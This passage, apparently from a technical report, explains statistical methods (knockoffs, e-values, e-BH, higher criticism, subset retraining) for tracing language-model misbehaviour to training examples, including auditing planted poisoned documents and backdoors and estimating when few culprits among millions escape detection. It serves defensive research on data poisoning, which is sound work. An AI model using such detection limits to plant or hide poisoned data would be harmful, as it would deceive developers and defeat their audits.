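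Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure isn't exactly valid, because the inclusions depend on each other. Every model trains on exactly 500 classes, but swapping one class with its artificial copy could produce a model with 499 or 501, so the swap changes the joint distribution. The effect is probably small with 1,000 classes, and deciding each class's inclusion by a separate coin flip would have avoided it. The check also doesn't control an error rate, because the length of the list was fixed at 100 whatever the share turned out to be.

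### Paraphrases as knockoffs

Retraining thousands of large language models is rarely feasible, so an alternative is to make knockoffs for a model that already exists. *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called KTD. Like PTDI, the conformal method described earlier, KTD tests whether a model was trained on particular texts, but it does not test whether those texts caused a behavior.

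KTD uses a small language model to paraphrase each text ten times. It then measures the size of the gradient for the original and for each paraphrase. Gradients are usually smaller for texts a model has trained on. W is the average gradient size of the paraphrases minus the gradient size of the original. KTD applies the exact version of the filter, with the +1.

The table shows the FDR that Hu, Wang and colleagues measured at a target of 10%, using one paraphrase or ten. They fine-tuned each model on part of each dataset and tested whether KTD could find that part.

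| Texts | Paraphrases | GPT-2 | Pythia 1.4B | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (WikiMIA) | 1 | 20.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| | 10 | 19.7% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 1 | 19.4% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| | 10 | 23.8% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| BBC news | 1 | 16.1% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| | 10 | 10.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

With ten paraphrases, the FDR was around or below the target in five of the nine tests but about twice the target in the other four, so KTD's guarantee doesn't hold. Its power was above 85% in every test except one on BBC news, where it was 35%.

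The most likely reason is that a paraphrase isn't interchangeable with its original. The swap condition requires that nobody could tell from the texts alone which one is the original. A machine paraphrase differs from human writing in vocabulary, length and style, and any of these can affect the gradient. KTD also sets its paraphrasing model to choose words fairly randomly, which may produce phrases to which other models assign low probability. If paraphrases of texts the model has never seen tend to have larger gradients than the originals, those originals will win more than half the comparisons and cause extra false flags.

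Hu, Wang and colleagues also blame imperfect paraphrases. To show that better ones would help, they selected unseen texts whose W values were more evenly distributed around zero, and the FDR then stayed close to or below the target. But this selection requires knowing which texts are unseen, and it imposes the symmetry that the guarantee assumes. The experiment shows what happens when the assumption holds, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to hold in practice.

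Averaging over ten paraphrases causes another problem. The paper's proof treats the ten comparisons as independent coin flips, although all ten involve the same original. With perfect paraphrases, an unseen original would beat all ten with a probability of 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the comparisons were independent. The difference between one value and the average of ten others also isn't symmetric in general. Averaging could raise or lower the FDR, but it can't be the main explanation, because the FDR on WikiMIA was already about 20% with a single paraphrase.

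Using more paraphrases can't make the swap condition hold, because it averages out the randomness of paraphrasing but not a consistent difference between human and machine text. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves a guarantee for imperfect knockoffs, but the guarantee counts only false flags whose knockoffs are close to exact. If every paraphrase has a recognizable style, that could leave out most false flags.

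The comparison with PTDI also suggests that the knockoffs are the source of KTD's excess error. On WikiMIA, at a target of 5%, the error rate was 13.1% for KTD, the knockoff method mentioned earlier, and 4.9% for PTDI. Liu and colleagues gave PTDI the same W's as KTD, so the two methods differed mainly in how they chose the cut-off. KTD assumes that the W's of unseen texts are symmetric around zero, while PTDI compares each W with those of texts known to be unseen. If paraphrasing shifts the W's of all unseen texts in the same direction, KTD's assumption fails, but PTDI's comparison remains fair because the W's of its reference texts shift too. However, PTDI needs a suitable set of unseen texts, which KTD was designed to avoid needing.

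Paraphrases would work even less well for attribution, because the model has trained on every suspect but on none of the paraphrases. Clean examples that the model has never seen have the same flaw.

The coin flips in subset retraining are valid because chance alone decides which column affects the model. A publisher could arrange something similar for the question KTD is used to answer. If it wrote two versions of every article and flipped a coin to decide which to publish, the unpublished version would be an exact knockoff. A model that had never trained on the article would be equally likely to favor either version. But the publisher would have to flip the coins before the model's developer collected the data.

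## What do e-values add?

E-values measure evidence on a different scale from p-values. They let a developer control the FDR however strongly the scores depend on each other, combine results from several seeds or knockoff runs, and stop retraining as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But a training example that causes the behavior usually needs stronger evidence to be flagged than with p-values. Searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that uses e-values for data attribution or poisoning detection, so the applications to training data below are proposals.

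### Betting against innocence

Suppose a developer suspects that a training example causes an unwanted behavior. They train two models with new seeds, one with the example and one without, and check which misbehaves more often, breaking ties with a coin flip. If the example doesn't affect how trained models behave, each model is equally likely to be judged worse.

Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1. For each new pair of models, the gambler bets 90% of their current wealth, at even odds, that the model trained with the suspect will be the worse one. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.9 and a loss by 0.1. If the suspect is innocent, the average multiplier is (1.9 + 0.1)/2 = 1, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 however many pairs the developer trains. If the suspect is a culprit, the wealth can grow quickly.

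The gambler's wealth is an e-value, meaning a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis because it would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true.

Markov's inequality limits how often a training example that did not contribute to the behavior gets a large e-value. Let E be the e-value of such an example, and let P be the probability that E reaches 1/α. Since E is never negative, its expected value is at least P · (1/α). That expected value is also at most 1, so P is at most α. So 1/E is a valid p-value, and an e-value of 100 is at least as strong evidence as a p-value of 0.01.

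Converting an e-value to a p-value loses some evidence. After 17 straight wins the gambler has 54,804, which gives a p-value of about 0.000018, although the chance of 17 straight wins is only 0.0000076. Converting a p-value to an e-value loses far more. One formula, 1/√p − 1, turns a p-value of 0.000025 into an e-value of just 199. E-values are therefore most useful when a developer can construct them directly, as in the betting game.

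### The e-BH procedure

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. For m suspects and a target level q, the e-BH procedure finds the largest k for which the kth largest e-value is at least m/(qk), then flags the k suspects with the largest e-values. If no k qualifies, it flags nothing.

The proof that this controls the FDR takes a few lines. Suppose the list has R flags. Every flagged suspect has an e-value of at least m/(qR), so

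1/R ≤ (q/m) · (its e-value).

A false flag adds 1/R to the FDP, and an innocent suspect without a flag adds nothing. Either way, an innocent suspect adds at most q/m times its e-value. The FDP is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the innocent suspects' e-values. Each of those has an expected value of at most 1, so

FDR ≤ q · (number of innocent suspects / m).

The last step adds up averages, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other. The e-BH procedure therefore doesn't need the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is a factor of 14.4 for a million p-values. This matters for attribution because all the scores come from one model and so can depend on each other.

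The procedure also tolerates small errors in the e-values. If the e-value for a training example that didn't contribute to the behavior has an expected value of up to 1.2 instead of 1, the proof gives an FDR of at most 1.2q. Wang and Ramdas know of no similarly simple result for p-values.

However, converting an influence score into an e-value requires a bound on its average for innocent examples. Suppose a developer counts negative scores as zero and knows that innocent examples then have an average score of at most μ. Dividing each score by μ gives e-values that e-BH can use, even if the scores have a heavy tail. But to flag 250 examples out of a million at q = 10%, the threshold m/(qk) is 40,000, so each flagged example would need a score at least 40,000 times μ, which few culprits are likely to reach.

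### How many wins does a flag need?

In the betting game, a suspect reaches 40,000 after 17 straight wins, since 1.9¹⁶ is 28,844 and 1.9¹⁷ is 54,804. The sign test, which computes a p-value from the number of wins, needs 16 straight wins to meet the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.000025, because their probability is 0.000015. With the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows arbitrary dependence as e-BH does, the sign test needs 20.

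A loss multiplies the wealth by 0.1 and a win multiplies it by 1.9, so a single loss leaves the wealth 19 times smaller than a win would have. With one loss, it takes 21 wins to reach 40,000. The table shows how many pairs of models each method needs, including the lost ones.

| Losses | Sign test, Benjamini–Hochberg | Betting 90%, e-BH | Sign test, Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
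| 1 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 26 | 28 |

A gambler who bet everything on every pair would reach the threshold of 40,000 after 16 wins, like the sign test, but a single loss would leave them with nothing. Betting 90% suits a culprit that wins about 95% of the pairs, but if the culprit wins less than 78%, the gambler will usually lose nearly everything. For a culprit that wins three quarters of the pairs, betting 50% works better and typically reaches the threshold after about 80 pairs. A developer who doesn't know how strong the effect is can split the initial stake between several bet sizes, because the total is still an e-value.

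Like the permutation test, the betting game takes too much compute to run on a million candidates but is practical for a shortlist. With 20 suspicious groups of examples and q = 10%, flagging only one group requires an e-value of at least 200, which takes nine straight wins.

### Stopping when the evidence is enough

With a p-value, the developer has to decide in advance how many models to train. If they instead keep adding pairs until the sign test's p-value falls below a fixed cut-off, they will eventually flag every innocent suspect. With betting, the developer can check the wealth after every pair and stop at any time. The chance that an innocent suspect's wealth ever reaches 40,000 is at most 1 in 40,000, however many pairs the developer adds. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) describes the same kind of betting for permutation tests, where it avoids many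 of the shuffles.

Early stopping could save much of the retraining. Suppose one of the 20 groups is responsible and wins every time. In each round, the developer trains one new model on all the data and one without each group still being tested, then drops any group that loses. A group that isn't responsible lasts two rounds on average, so the whole test takes about 56 training runs. The permutation test described earlier took 126, but it offered a stricter guarantee by limiting the chance of any false flag to 5%. Dropping a group after one loss means missing some responsible groups, but it can't raise the FDR above its target.

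The groups share a model in each round, so the developer has to be careful about when to stop testing. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that a group's wealth may not be a valid e-value if the decision to stop depends on results for other groups. Suppose the developer tests group A first, then tests group B against the same full-data models in the same order. If the fourth full-data model behaved unusually well in A's test, it will probably also behave better than the model trained without B, which would make B lose its fourth bet. Stopping B's test after the third pair would avoid that loss and inflate B's wealth.

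Wang and colleagues prove that stopping is safe if each round's results depend on earlier rounds only through the experimenter's choices for that round. Results within a round can depend on each other in any way. Training new models for every round meets this condition, so the developer can, for example, stop when the list reaches a certain length or use the results so far to decide which suspects to test next. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) studies how to use earlier results to choose what to test next in a general setting.

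### Averaging over seeds, checkpoints and queries

The average of several e-values for the same null hypothesis is also an e-value, even if the e-values depend on each other. Averaging p-values doesn't generally give a valid p-value. A developer could average e-values computed with ten seeds, at ten checkpoints of one training run, or for ten prompts on which the model misbehaved.

Multiplying e-values, as in the betting game, builds up evidence much faster, but each new e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. E-values from new training runs can meet this condition, but those from checkpoints of the same run usually can't, because an innocent example that looks influential at one checkpoint will probably look influential at the next.

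An average can also dilute strong evidence. If an example has an e-value of 100,000 for one prompt and zero for nine others, its average is only 10,000, too low for a list of 250. A flag based on the average is less informative too. When each prompt has its own null hypothesis, the average tests the hypothesis that the example contributed to none of the ten failures, so a correct flag shows only that it contributed to at least one.

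### Conformal e-values

Clean examples can supply e-values as well as p-values. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, wanted to fix an instability in conformal outlier detection. The usual method splits the clean data at random, trains a detector on one part and compares the suspects with the other. A new split can produce a different list. They instead repeat the analysis with several splits, average the resulting e-values and apply e-BH. In each analysis, a suspect that scores below a threshold t gets an e-value of zero, and a suspect at or above t gets

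e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of clean examples that score at least t),

where n is the number of clean examples used for comparison. The method sets t with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a tenth of the final target level.

These are e-values only in a relaxed sense. A single innocent suspect's e-value can average more than 1, but the expected sum over all innocent suspects is at most m. The e-BH proof uses only this sum, so the guarantee still holds.

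In the main simulations, Bashari and colleagues used 2,000 clean examples, half for training the detector, and 1,000 suspects, of which 10% were outliers. They averaged e-values from ten analyses, set the FDR target at 10% and repeated everything 100 times on the same data to see how much the lists varied. They compared this with AdaDetect, a conformal method that relies on a single split. Both methods kept the FDP below the target on average, and the lists from averaged e-values varied less. Averaging could also find more outliers when they were easy to detect, but AdaDetect found more when they were hard to detect.

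Some analyses can count more than others. In tests on four real datasets, including credit card fraud, Bashari and colleagues combined ten detectors of varying quality. Giving more weight to detectors whose highest scores were clearly separated from the rest produced more discoveries and more stable lists than weighting all ten equally. The weights can depend on the data, as long as they treat clean examples and suspects alike. For attribution, a developer could give more weight to the seeds whose influence scores separate most clearly.

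This method works least well when culprits are rare. Bashari and colleagues warn that it can lose power when few discoveries are likely. It also has the same resolution limit as conformal p-values, since no e-value can exceed n + 1 with n clean examples. With 40,000 clean examples, a suspect could reach the threshold of 40,000 only by getting the maximum in every analysis. If one of ten seeds gave a zero, the suspect's average would fall to about 36,000. The developer would need more clean examples for a suspect to reach the threshold despite an occasional zero.

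*Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a formula without a threshold, which gives valid e-values in the strict sense. The formula applies a positive function to all the scores, then divides the suspect's result by the average result over the suspect and the clean examples. The e-value is again at most one more than the number of clean examples.

### One list from many knockoff runs

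The knockoff filter has a similar instability, because a new set of knockoffs can change the list. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, found that the filter is a special case of e-BH. If T is the filter's cut-off and W measures how far an original beats its knockoff, the corresponding e-value is zero for examples with W below T, and for the others

e = m / (1 + number of examples with W ≤ −T).

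Applying e-BH to these numbers gives exactly the filter's list. The numbers, too, are e-values in the relaxed sense, by the same coin-flip argument that proves the knockoff guarantee. Ren and Barber therefore run the filter many times with new knockoffs each time, average each example's e-values across runs and apply e-BH to the averages. The FDR stays at or below q for any number of runs.

The individual runs need a stricter target than the final list. Suppose a million examples include 250 culprits that every run finds, while the false flags differ from run to run. With a target of 10% per run, each run makes about 28 false flags, and the culprits' e-values are about 1,000,000/28, or 36,000. This is below the required 40,000, so the final list is empty. With a target of 5% per run, the e-values are about 76,000 and all 250 culprits are flagged. Ren and Barber recommend setting the runs'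 target at half the final one, which worked consistently well in their simulations.

Those simulations had 600 or 800 variables, of which 50 or 80 had an effect, and averaged 50 runs. The combined lists varied much less than lists from single runs and had a substantially lower FDR. Power was about the same when effects were strong and lower when they were weak. Ren and Barber also looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to the drug lopinavir, repeating the analysis 50 times on 1,840 virus samples and 219 mutations. With averaging, nearly every mutation was on the list in almost all of the repetitions or almost none. The original filter's list often changed between repetitions but included more mutations on average.

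With subset retraining, a developer could combine 50 runs without training any new models. But averaging removes only the randomness of the knockoffs, so a list based on another set of trained models could still differ. The filter's minimum of ten flags at q = 10% also remains, because no e-value exceeds m.

### The price in power

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target, so it could have flagged more examples. The gap arises because the proof that e-BH controls the FDR relies on a loose upper bound. The bound includes the full e-value of each wrongly flagged example, even the part above the flagging threshold, as well as the e-values of unflagged examples that didn't contribute to the behavior.

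The closest AI application that the searches found is *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that used language models to propose and test claims about how other models behave. Without statistical control, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Adding e-BH brought the FDR down to around the target of 10%, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Some of this loss may not come from e-BH itself, because the procedure used half the queries to confirm the claims, and it calculated p-values first and converted them into e-values, which wastes evidence.

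Madras and colleagues recovered some of the power with a method called DISCO. In e-BH, the user has to set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and a maximum five times too high makes the threshold for e-values five times higher. DISCO uses the number of hypotheses actually tested instead. To keep the guarantee, it bases the search on only the approximate size of each e-value and stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value or its number of tests reaches a preset limit. It made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee. A developer who retrains suspects one by one until the computing budget runs out also doesn't know in advance how many hypotheses will be tested.

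Another improvement needs no extra information. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, introduced closed e-BH, which always flags at least as many suspects as e-BH. To check a list, it considers every set A of suspects and asks what the FDP would be if A were exactly the set of innocent suspects. It accepts the list if, for every A,

average e-value in A ≥ (FDP if A is the innocent set) / q.

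One of these sets is the real innocent set, so the real FDP is at most q times the average e-value of the innocent suspects. That average has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most q.

If three suspects have e-values of 60, 39 and 11, and q = 5%, e-BH flags the first two. Its threshold for each flagged suspect's e-value is 60 to flag one, 30 to flag two and 20 to flag three. (The paper reports only one flag, but 39 is above 30.) Closed e-BH flags all three because the e-values exceed its thresholds of 6.7 for each suspect, 13.3 for the average of each pair and 20 for the average of all three.

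*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) proves that every procedure that controls the FDR is a special case of this approach. The paper also uses the approach to improve the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. On its three largest datasets, with 4,289 to 7,128 hypotheses, the improved version made 8% to 22% more discoveries at a target FDR of 10%. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) extends the approach to Benjamini–Hochberg.

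When culprits are rare, closed e-BH may add almost nothing to e-BH. Suppose every unflagged suspect has an e-value of zero, as in a single conformal or knockoff analysis. Let A contain one flagged suspect and all the unflagged ones. For a list of 250 out of a million, the condition then requires the flagged suspect in A to have an e-value of at least 39,990, compared with 40,000 for e-BH. The three-suspect example gains more because it doesn't have many unflagged suspects with e-values near zero.

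Further refinements of the procedure won't remove this limit. *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves that for e-values with arbitrary dependence, no procedure can uniformly improve on certain versions of closed e-BH, including, when q is small enough, the one that uses plain averages. More power has to come from stronger e-values or more knowledge about them. For example, Wang and Ramdas show that knowing the distribution of e-values for innocent examples can justify multiplying every e-value by a constant, often between 1.3 and 10 in simple settings. In the betting game with 17 pairs, the developer knows this distribution exactly, but the constant is only about 1.05, so a suspect still needs 17 straight wins.

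## Can a few culprits in a million be found under such guarantees?

Any of these procedures can avoid false flags by flagging nothing. Their ability to find culprits depends on how far the culprits' scores stand out and how many models the developer can train. Finding 250 culprits among a million examples by retraining would take tens of thousands of models, and probably more. The search becomes practical if the developer tests sources before individual examples, uses scores that take little compute to choose a shortlist, or audits only the fine-tuning data.

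### How far must a culprit stand out?

Suppose the scores of innocent examples are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of a million such scores is typically about 4.9. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag 250 examples at q = 10% only if each scores at least 4.1, whether the p-values come from clean examples or from retraining.

The culprits' scores vary too, so if they averaged 4.1, only half would be above that cut-off. The table assumes 250 culprits whose scores also have a standard deviation of 1. About 32 innocent scores would exceed 4 by chance, and the third column compares the surplus over 32 with the chance variation in the number of innocent scores above 4.

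| Culprits' average score | Scores above 4 | Surplus, in standard deviations | Culprits flagged at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 1 | almost none |
| 2.5 | 48 | 3 | about 1 |
| 3 | 71 | 7 | about 11 |
| 4 | 157 | 22 | about 100 |
| 5 | 242 | 37 | about 205 |

To flag 80% of the culprits, the procedure needs them to score about 4.9 on average, as high as the most extreme innocent example.

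When the culprits' scores average 3, the developer can be practically certain that the data contains some culprits, because chance alone would almost never produce 71 scores above 4. But about 32 of those 71 examples are innocent, and the developer can't tell which ones from their scores. The procedure flags only about 11 of the 250 culprits.

### Detecting a group without identifying its members

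Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, worked out when this happens. They developed an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young researcher pleased to find 11 significant results in 250 tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin's statistic, called higher criticism, does this at every cut-off t and keeps the largest result:

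HC = maximum over t of √N · (share of p-values at or below t − t) / √(t(1 − t)).

It tests a single null hypothesis, that all N examples are innocent.

For weak effects, the best place to look is at twice the culprits' average score. Few culprits score that high, but innocent examples become rare faster as scores rise. In one simulation, Donoho and Jin hid 1,000 culprits with an average score of 2.04 among a million examples. Over 100 repetitions, higher criticism separated datasets with and without culprits well. At q = 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would usually flag at most two of the 1,000 culprits.

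In theory, there are three possible outcomes, depending on how rare the culprits are and how strongly they score. If they are too rare or too weak, no test can reliably tell that they exist. If they are strong enough, a test can identify many of them individually. Between these two regions, a test can show that culprits exist but can't identify most of them. For 250 culprits in a million examples, the lower boundary is an average culprit score of about 1.7, and the upper boundary is about 4.1.

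The lower boundary is too optimistic for a dataset of this size, because the theory describes the limit as N grows. In the simulations in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), the higher criticism statistic had to exceed about 3.3 to keep the false alarm rate at 5%, even without p-values below 1/N, which make it unstable. With 250 culprits whose scores average 2, the expected surplus of high scores is only about 1.1 standard deviations at the best cut-off. If their scores average about 2.5, the test has roughly an even chance of detecting that culprits are present. With fewer than about 30 culprits in a million, higher criticism in theory has no advantage over checking whether the largest score is too large to be due to chance.

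The test also depends on accurate p-values. For a leukemia dataset with 3,571 genes, Donoho and Jin calculated a p-value of about 0.00005 by assuming normal scores, but about 0.01 by repeatedly shuffling the data. Influence scores may have much heavier tails, and if they also depend on each other, a shared shift could produce a surplus of small p-values without any culprits. If a developer can rule out these explanations, a positive result is a good reason to retrain, though it isn't evidence against any particular example.

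### What would retraining cost?

Retraining can make a culprit stand out more, because averaging over many runs reduces seed noise. Suppose a developer trains pairs of models, one with a suspect and one without, and the suspect's effect is d standard deviations of the difference within a pair. After n pairs, the suspect's expected score is d√n. An 80% chance of exceeding 4.1 requires an expected score of 4.9, so

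n = (4.9/d)².

If d is 1, 24 pairs are enough. If d is 0.1, the developer needs about 2,400 pairs, or 4,800 training runs, for one suspect. Testing only 20 suspects allows a looser cut-off, even with the Bonferroni correction, but each suspect still needs about 1,300 pairs. A shortlist therefore saves money mainly by reducing the number of suspects to test.

Subset retraining uses the same models to test every example. Lin and colleagues, who combined it with knockoffs to estimate average marginal effects, set the number of models by the rule

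M = c · k · log₂(N),

where k is the number of culprits and c is a constant that they varied between experiments. In their main results, c ranged from 8 to 48. With k = 250, N = 1,000,000 and c = 16, the rule gives about 80,000 models.

Even this estimate may be too low. The value of 16 comes partly from an experiment with 50 poisoned photographs, where 12,500 models gave a recall of 54%. Each example accounts for an average of 2% of a backdoor's effect if 50 examples share responsibility, but only 0.4% if 250 do. Measuring an effect one fifth as large with the same relative precision takes 25 times as many models, while the rule increases the number only fivefold for the larger k. Correcting for this gives about 400,000 models.

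For models like those of Souly and colleagues, an audit under the unadjusted rule would take roughly 1.4 million GPU-hours for a model with 600 million parameters and 770 million GPU-hours for one with 13 billion. These estimates assume that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, that a GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, and that each model sees half the data on average. A large company could afford the smaller audit, but the larger one would cost far more than training the model did.

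Gradient-based scores take much less computing. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compute a gradient for every training example once, which takes roughly as much computing as one pass of training, and store it in compressed form. They can then reuse the stored gradients for any number of questions about the model's behavior. With a small model, scoring 233,000 examples for 1,000 test inputs took 7 seconds, versus 211 with an earlier method. They also applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds on this storage method to trace a loss of safety to training documents, keeping 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

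Another way to save compute is to simulate retraining on subsets. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) chooses 1,000 subsets of about 11.4 million examples. For each subset, it trains a small correction to a fixed model's outputs, meant to imitate the effect of training on that subset. It then estimates each example's influence with a sparse regression. STRIDE predicted the results of real retraining better than the strongest competing methods and ran more than 12 times faster.

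In STRIDE's theory, the number of subsets has to grow in proportion to k · log(N/k), where k is the number of influential examples and N is the number of training examples. This quantity is about 617 for 50 influential examples but about 2,700 for 250, well above the 1,000 subsets STRIDE used. STRIDE also assumes that the effects of examples add up, which is wrong for near-duplicates and for a backdoor that needs a minimum number of documents. Neither LoRIF nor STRIDE supplies valid p-values, so the developer would still need a large clean reference set or some retraining.

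### Testing sources before examples

Culprits often come from the same source, such as one website or one contractor. Testing sources first reduces the number of both suspects and culprits. It also helps with redundancy, because removing a source removes all its culprits at once.

Lin and colleagues tried this on a million Amazon book reviews by 307,159 users. They sorted the users by the date of their first review, divided them into 308 groups of up to 1,000, and poisoned the reviews of 15 users, ten in one group and five in another. For each model, they flipped a coin to decide whether to include each group, then another for each user in the included groups. They used one regression to look for influential groups and a second to look for influential users within the groups flagged by the first.

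With 1,588 models, the method found about nine of the 15 poisoned users (60% recall) with nearly 100% precision. Testing all the users directly with the same number of models found none. The two-step analysis was also faster, taking 49 seconds instead of 741 for each mistake it traced.

Grouping helps less when the culprits are spread across many groups. Here, all 15 were in two of the 308 groups. If each had been in a different group, the first step would have had to find 15 groups with weaker signals, and the second would have had to search about 15,000 users instead of 2,000. Grouping would help even less if 250 planted documents came from 250 different websites.

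### Screening with scores, then confirming with new runs

The shortlist can be chosen with scores that take little compute and have no error guarantee, as long as retraining then tests it with new evidence.

Suppose all million examples are innocent and the developer shortlists the 1,000 with the highest scores. Their p-values are all at most about 0.001 because the developer chose the most extreme scores. If the developer applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values as if there had been only 1,000 tests, the procedure flags all 1,000 examples at q = 10%. If the developer instead computed independent p-values for the shortlist from new training runs, the procedure would flag nothing in nine audits out of ten.

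Barber and Candès (2016) studied this problem in linear regression in *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference*. They split the observations in two, using one part to choose a shortlist of variables and the other to test it with knockoffs. They warn that running the knockoff filter on all the observations after screening would lead to a much higher false discovery rate, because the test would reuse the observations that had made some irrelevant variables look influential by chance.

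They also found a safe way to reuse the first part of the data. For those observations, they make each knockoff an exact copy of the original, so the old data can't favor either one. The old data can still help rank the pairs, while the new data determines whether the original scores higher than its knockoff. In simulations, this gave considerably more power than discarding the first part. The same idea works for subset retraining, where each trained model is an observation. A developer could screen with the first 1,000 models, then reuse them this way alongside 1,000 new ones.

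The two-step method of Lin and colleagues uses the same models for both steps, but this doesn't cause the same problem. It chooses groups using the groups' coin flips, not individual users' flips. An innocent user's own flips don't affect the models' behavior, so they don't affect which groups the method chooses. That user and their knockoff therefore still have equal chances in the second step.

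After screening, the guarantee covers only the suspects on the shortlist, and culprits that the screen missed can still affect the tests. Barber and Candès explain that in ordinary regression, an innocent variable can look influential because it is correlated with an influential variable that the screen missed. A developer who retrains the model can avoid this by removing only the suspect or by flipping a separate coin to decide whether to include each example. In both cases, the suspect's presence is unrelated to whether the missed culprits are present.

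But missed culprits can still hide the effect of those on the shortlist. Suppose the screen finds 100 of 250 planted documents and the developer tests them as a group. The other 150 remain in every model's training data. If those 150 are enough to install the backdoor on their own, removing the 100 changes nothing, and the test will probably not flag them. A screen that feeds a confirmation test therefore needs a long shortlist, with suspects grouped by source or similarity.

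### Auditing only the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, each training run takes less compute, and culprits don't have to stand out as far. If 50 of 5,000 examples are culprits, a list of 50 at q = 10% requires scores of at least 3.1 instead of 4.1. Testing every example would still take a lot of compute, because the rule of Lin and colleagues with c = 16 calls for training about 9,800 models. If the examples come from 100 contributors and two are responsible, testing contributors instead takes about 210 models by the same rule.

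Retraining can take a lot of compute, even in research that makes no claims about error rates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining.

An audit of fine-tuning data can't find a cause in the pretraining data, and such a cause may survive later training. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a partly pretrained model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. If an audit of the fine-tuning set finds nothing, the developer should therefore check whether the model misbehaved before fine-tuning.

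### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a language model on 20,000 examples written by 400 contractors, 50 each. Testers notice that the model recommends an unproven supplement in 30% of its answers to questions about sleep. The model didn't do this before fine-tuning, so an auditor looks for the cause in the fine-tuning data.

She can't retrain the model 20,000 times, and the company can act on contractors, so she first chooses contractors as the unit of testing. Two of them worked from the same template and wrote nearly identical answers, so she treats them as one, leaving 399 units. She decides all this before looking at any influence scores.

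The null hypothesis for each unit is that adding its examples to the rest of the fine-tuning data doesn't make the resulting models recommend the supplement more often. A contractor is a culprit if their examples have this effect and innocent if they don't, regardless of whether the examples praise the supplement or never mention it.

To screen the units, she computes gradient-based influence scores for the original model's bad answers, averages them within each unit and shortlists the 20 units with the highest averages. She also fixes the rest of the plan in advance, including the number of runs and the correction for multiple tests.

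To confirm the shortlist, she fine-tunes 12 models on all the data and, for each shortlisted unit, 12 more on the data without that unit, all with new random seeds. This takes 252 runs, or about 500 GPU-hours if each run takes two. With e-values, she could stop testing some units early. She asks every model 100 new questions about sleep and computes a permutation p-value for each unit. If the rate of recommendations varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a unit that raises the rate by 6 points has about an 80% chance of getting a p-value of 0.004 or less. She will probably miss units with much smaller effects.

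The 20 tests share the same 12 full-data models, so their p-values depend on each other. She therefore uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction at q = 10%, which compares the kth smallest p-value with 0.00139k.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.0014 | flagged |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | flagged |
| 3 | 0.0035 | 0.0042 | flagged |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0056 | not flagged |

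The other 16 p-values are larger still and also miss their limits, so the list has three units. The auditor can truthfully write:

"We used influence scores to choose 20 of 399 units for testing, and flagged three as making the model recommend the supplement more often. The method we used keeps the average share of false flags at or below 10%."

She can't write that each flagged contractor is 90% likely to be responsible, because the 10% is an average over repetitions of the audit. She also hasn't cleared the other 396 units. She never retrained without 379 of them, and she could have missed a modest effect among the remaining 17. The result doesn't show which of a contractor's 50 examples mattered or whether anyone meant to promote the supplement.

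If the company planned to dismiss the flagged contractors, she should have chosen a stricter standard before the tests. The Bonferroni correction at 5% would have required a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so she would have flagged only the first two units. In return, she could have reported that the method has at most a 5% chance of producing any false flags.

To find out whether removing the three units would fix the model, she fine-tunes 12 more models on all the data and 12 without any of the three units, then compares their answers to another set of questions. She needs new runs because her earlier measurements probably overestimate the three units' effects, since units were more likely to be flagged if chance exaggerated their effects.

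## Do the guarantees survive deliberate poisoning?

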